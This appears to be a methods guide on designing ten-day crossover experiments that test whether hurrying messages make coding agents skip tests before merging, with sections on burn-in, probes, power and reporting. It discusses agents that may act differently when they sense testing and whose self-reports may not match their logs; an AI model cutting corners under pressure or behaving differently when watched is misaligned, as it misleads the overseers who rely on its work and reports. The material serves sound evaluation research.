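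How long runs last is also worth reporting. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival analysis, a method from medicine, to separate early from late failures. A survival curve shows the share of runs still going after each day. If a power cut stops a run on day six, analysts count it as having survived until then and treat what would have happened next as unknown. This works only if the power cut was unrelated to how the run was going.

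In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find a piece of information during a long security task and use it many steps later. Many runs failed before finding it. Shao and colleagues reported the success rate among all runs and among only those that found the information. The second rate helps to explain where agents fail, but it does not allow a fair comparison between conditions, because a condition can change which runs find the information.

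They also logged infrastructure failures separately from failures of the agent. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a hurried agent may start many jobs at once and exhaust the server's memory, which looks like a technical fault. Researchers should therefore compare the number of such faults between conditions before treating them as unrelated to the condition.

Repeating failed runs until one finishes has the same effect as dropping the failures. For some of their additional models, Zheng and colleagues used the last complete attempt for each planned run. This rule stops them from picking the attempt with the best result, but it would hide the effect of any condition that made runs less likely to finish.

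A paired schedule preserves some comparisons when a run stops early for an unrelated reason. If a run is planned as five hurried days followed by five calm ones and ends on day five, it has no calm days to compare with the hurried ones. If each pair of days had one hurried and one calm day, with a coin flip deciding the order, the run would still provide two complete pairs. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* recommends such blocks for N-of-1 trials because patients may drop out.

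### What to fix in advance

Each choice described here can change the result, so researchers should make them before the first run starts. They need to write down:

- the estimand, the outcome and the unit of analysis
- the number of runs and when each one ends
- the rule for drawing schedules, and any burn-in
- the main test, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided
- what counts as an infrastructure failure, and when they will repeat a run

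*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) adds that researchers should commit to the list of random assignments before the runs, so that others can check that the outcomes didn't influence it. Panossian (2026) went further in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, which tested whether two models write more similar programs when they get a theory as explicit instructions instead of prose. To assign the formats within 16 pairs, he used 16 random bits from a public source run by the US standards agency NIST. He took the bits only after sealing and timestamping his plan, so nobody could have known the assignment when he wrote the plan.

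Both of Panossian's hypotheses failed, passing 19 of 108 planned checks. One of the 20 significance tests was clearly positive, even after correcting for the number of tests. Without the sealed plan, it could easily have been presented as the main result, but Panossian reports it as one positive test within a failed hypothesis.

A fixed plan also makes a surprising change easier to interpret. Shao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash found the hidden information in 95.4% of runs when given a hint, compared with 65.5% when given an uninformative message of the same length. When they repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same tasks, messages, order and test, the hint made the agent less likely to find the information. Because they had changed only the model, they could attribute the reversal to the model rather than to a different analysis.

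## What does a complete ten-day study look like?

Suppose a company has 20 software teams, each with its own repository and its own agent, and wants to know whether managers should stop hurrying the agents. Researchers can observe one ten-day run per team. All figures for this study are invented. The share of merges tested in a block has a standard deviation (s) of 10 percentage points between runs, and the shares in a run's two blocks have a correlation (r) of 0.6.

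### The question and the outcome

The estimand is the average difference between the share of merges an agent tests on days two to five of a hurried block and the share it would test on the same days of a calm block. This suits the managers' decision, because their agents are already at work and the messages could stop at any time. Measuring the effect of ten unbroken days of pressure would require runs that never switch conditions.

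The primary outcome is the share of merges that the agent tests. The researchers calculate it from the logs of every run because the agent's own answers may not match what it does. They exclude merges from planted tasks. Each run contributes one share per block, however many merges the block contains.

Hurrying and calm messages are the same length and arrive equally often, so they fill the context window at the same rate. Shao and colleagues gave their messages matching byte and line counts, and their software blocked a run from starting if anyone had changed the approved text.

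### Order, burn-in and start times

Ten agents get hurrying messages for five days and then calm ones for five days, and the other ten get them in the reverse order. Two matched runs per repository, each under one condition, would be as precise as this design and would avoid carryover, but the teams' live colleagues can't be duplicated. Putting different teams under different conditions would double the standard error. One-day blocks would leave too little time for carryover to fade.

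The crossover biases the estimate by half the difference between the two carryovers. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, extend the main reporting guideline for medical trials to crossovers and ask researchers to justify the assumption that carryover is negligible. In this study, the justification has to come from a pilot.

The burn-in is the first 24 hours of every block, including the first. If carryover decays geometrically, as described earlier, this reduces the bias from 2.0 points to 0.9. A two-day burn-in would reduce it to 0.4 but discard 40% of the merges. A six-hour burn-in would remove the same hours of the day from every block, whereas a 24-hour burn-in removes every hour of the day equally.

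The 20 runs start 8 hours and 24 minutes apart, which spreads the starts evenly over one week. It also spreads them evenly around the clock, with one start time every 72 minutes. If every run started on Monday at 9 a.m., every switch would come on a Saturday morning, when few requests arrive.

Half the runs in each condition order get inline probes, which makes four combinations of order and probing. The researchers randomly assign the four combinations within each group of four consecutive starts, so every combination has five runs spread across the week. Each run has its own memory store.

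### Probes

The researchers divide each run into 40 six-hour intervals, counted from its start, and pick one random probe time in each. The four runs in a group use the same probe times. Probing exactly every six hours could repeatedly catch the agent at the same point in its compaction cycle, and Poisson timing could leave long gaps between probes.

Each probe is a planted task, because a question would remind the agent of the testing rule. The working agent gets the task in ten runs, and in the other ten only a copy of the agent gets it, in a private repository.

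Comparing these halves shows whether inline tasks change the agent's ordinary work. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* presents 14 expert recommendations for medical trials, including judging whether measurement is likely to cause bias and deciding whether to collect data on it. Researchers studying only whether the agent hurries should use forked probes in all 20 runs. The split is worthwhile here because this study's researchers also want to know whether inline tasks would be acceptable in later studies of agents that can't be copied.

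### The analysis plan

The main analysis is the crossover estimate, which weights the two orders equally. The randomisation test redraws the orders using the original assignment rule, which allows 7,776 assignments. A 95% confidence interval is calculated from the variation between runs.

They also compare the first blocks alone, which have no carryover from an earlier condition. They report this comparison regardless of the result and never use it to choose the main analysis, because choosing the analysis this way caused the false positives of the two-stage procedure.

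If the agent wrecks its repository, the run stays in the analysis, with bounds on what the missing days could have shown. The plan must also cover technical failures. In the main experiment by Shao and colleagues, the same software error ended seven of 276 runs. Five of these had received the uninformative message, two had received no message, and none had received the useful hint. The original plan did not cover such runs, so the researchers chose a rule before looking at the outcomes and calculated how far the missing results could have changed the comparison.

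### What the study can detect

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

| Comparison | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried and calm, all 20 runs | 2.0 | 5.6 points |
| Hurried and calm, ten runs with forked probes only | 2.8 | 7.9 points |
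| Average testing with inline and with forked probes | 4.0 | 11.2 points |
| Effect of hurrying with inline and with forked probes | 4.0 | 11.2 points |
| Hurried and calm, first blocks only | 4.5 | 12.5 points |

With so few runs, the exact thresholds are slightly higher, at about 6 points for hurrying and 12 for reactivity.

Reactivity is harder to detect than the effect of hurrying because the researchers have to compare ten runs with ten others, rather than each run with itself. Ruling reactivity out is harder still. Even if both groups tested the same share of merges, the 95% interval for the difference would extend from about −8 to +8 points. If there is no reactivity, the study would need about 135 runs to have an 80% chance of an interval entirely within 5 points of zero.

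Pakhomov and Nijkamp faced the same problem when they planned a study of how an agent's history affects its success. Their design could detect differences of 8 to 10 points, but showing that a difference was smaller than 5 points would have taken about three times as much data.

Half the runs have inline probes, so if those probes change the effect of hurrying by 11 points, the 20-run estimate is 5.5 points away from the effect in agents without inline probes. That error is almost as large as the smallest effect the study can detect. The researchers should therefore always report the estimate from the ten runs with forked probes beside the main one, even if they find no significant reactivity.

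### The pilot

The pilot uses four old repositories, with scripted replies in place of colleagues. Each repository gets two ten-day runs. In one run, the agent gets five days of messages urging it to hurry, then five days of calm ones. In the other, all the messages are calm. The pilot takes 80 days of run time, compared with 200 for the main study.

| Measurement | Result that would change the design | Change |
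|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in testing after the pressure ends, by number of merges | Still above 5 points after 20 merges, but gone after 40 | Use a two-day burn-in |
| The same shortfall, with logs of notes and scripts | No smaller on day ten than on day seven, or the agent still uses a note or script from the hurried days | Keep each run under one condition |
| Standard deviation of the difference between a run's two blocks | About 14 points (r = 0) instead of 9 (r = 0.6) | Use 50 runs to keep the same precision, or keep each run under one condition |
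| Share of merges tested by unprobed copies and by the originals | A gap of more than 8 points | Repair the copying or do without copies |

For the last measurement, the researchers copy each agent at 40 random times and let the copy continue to its next merge. With 320 comparisons, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points. They also compare a few scripted continuations with the live run step by step, because copies can agree with one another and still differ from the live run.

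A pilot of this size gives only rough estimates. If it finds a standard deviation of 9 points for the difference between blocks, the true value could be from about 6 to 20. The average shortfall over the five days after the pressure has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the pilot could easily miss a carryover large enough to matter. The logs may be more informative, because finding even one merge script that skips the full tests would show how an effect could become permanent.

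The researchers shouldn't use the pilot to predict the effect of hurrying or combine its results with the main data. In a pilot by Shao and colleagues, four of five agents found the hidden information after an uninformative message, compared with two of five without one. The direction reversed in the main experiment, where 65% found it after the message and 73% without. An earlier pilot was more useful because it showed that only two of five pairs of runs reached the planned intervention point, so the researchers moved the intervention earlier. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) provides a separate checklist for reporting randomised pilots, including crossovers.

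### Three harder cases

If **the agent cannot be copied**, ten runs still get inline tasks and the other ten get none. The main outcome comes from the logs, so its precision stays the same. The researchers lose the planted-task results from agents that have never seen such a task. They can recover a few of these results by giving each unprobed agent one task after its last counted merge, when the task can no longer affect the main outcome. Ten yes-or-no results have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only a very large difference from the inline runs would be detectable.

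If the researchers can do only one run, they can divide its 240 hours into six pairs of 20-hour blocks and flip a coin for the order within each pair. With six pairs, a two-sided randomisation test can reach the 5% level, which it could not with five pairs of days. The 20-hour blocks also start at different times of day. Each block contains only about 17 merges, so the researchers keep every merge and accept that carryover will probably make the effect look smaller. They send any probes to copies of the agent.

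Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues (2015), in *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015*, suggest alternating the order systematically, as in ABBA, when a patient's condition may steadily worsen. The repository's tests also get slower over time, but a strictly alternating order leaves only two possible schedules, too few for a randomisation test. Flipping a coin for the order within each short pair already limits the bias from a steady trend to 20 hours' worth of change. Even a clear result would apply only to this run.

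If **the condition leaves permanent traces**, each agent stays under one condition for all ten days. With ten teams per condition, the standard error is 4 points and the smallest detectable effect is 11 points. The researchers should then drop the inline probes, because the study could only detect a change of at least 22 points in the effect of hurrying.

If the researchers can copy the agent and simulate its colleagues, they can instead fork each run before any pressure begins and never switch a branch back. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used a similar design to study what agents do when reliable tools silently become unreliable. After 40 turns of shared history, each run split into three branches. In one, a previously reliable group of tools became reliable again. In another, a new group became reliable, and in the third, nothing changed. DeepSeek v4 Pro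 often settled on one group during the shared history and kept using it in the branches. Because branches can inherit such a habit from the run they share, the repository study would still need many runs.

### What to report

Reports of crossover trials often leave out what readers need to check them. Li and colleagues reviewed 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments. Only 5% explained why they used a crossover, and 42% had no washout and gave no reason. A margin of error that accounted for the pairing appeared in 23%, while 72% presented their results as if each treatment had gone to a separate group. Reports on single patients have similar gaps. Shamseer and colleagues cite a review of 100 such reports, in which 91% did not say whether the researchers had assessed carryover and 97% did not say whether they had assessed period effects.

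Researchers can adapt several published checklists for agents. Dwan and colleagues ask for results by order and period, and for the correlation between periods, which helps others plan their studies. Vohra, Shamseer and colleagues (2015), in *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015 Statement*, ask for the planned and completed sequences, with reasons for any change. Their checklist suits the single-run design. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* covers single-case experiments more broadly. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) covers trials in which whole groups of people switch treatments, which are similar in structure to a run with many merges.

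These medical checklists don't cover copied agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers report how often restored copies matched the live run, and found no such figure reported for any of the earlier copying methods they examined.

The table below combines these recommendations with details specific to long agent runs.

| What to report | For the repository study |
|---|---|
| Reason for the design | Why matched runs were impossible, and the pilot's evidence that carryover is small |
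| Estimand and outcome | Days two to five of each block; share of merges tested, from logs |
| Agent | Versions of the model and harness, compaction rule, memory tools, and any change during the study |
| Sample size | Values of s and r, where they came from, and the smallest detectable effects |
| Assignment | The rule, the random seed, and the date on which the researchers fixed the plan |
| Sequence | Planned and delivered conditions for every run, with reasons for differences |
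| Timing | Start, switch and end of each run, with weekday and time zone; the 24-hour burn-in |
| Messages | Full text, and when the agent received each one |
| Probes | Full text; whether inline or forked; times drawn, sent and first read; tokens since the last compaction |
| Copies | What the snapshot included, how many restorations failed, and how often copies matched the live run |
| State at the start of each block | Duration of the full tests, size of the history, and notes or scripts that mention testing |
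| Losses | Runs started, finished and analysed, by order, block and type of probe, with reasons |
| Results | Mean, standard deviation and number of runs for each order in each block; differences within runs; the effect with its 95% interval; the correlation between blocks |
| Reactivity | Both comparisons of inline and forked probes, with intervals, and the effect of hurrying without inline probes |
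| Harm | Accidents under each condition, such as merges that broke the main version |
| Data | A log of every merge, labelled by run, block and time, so that others can repeat the analysis |
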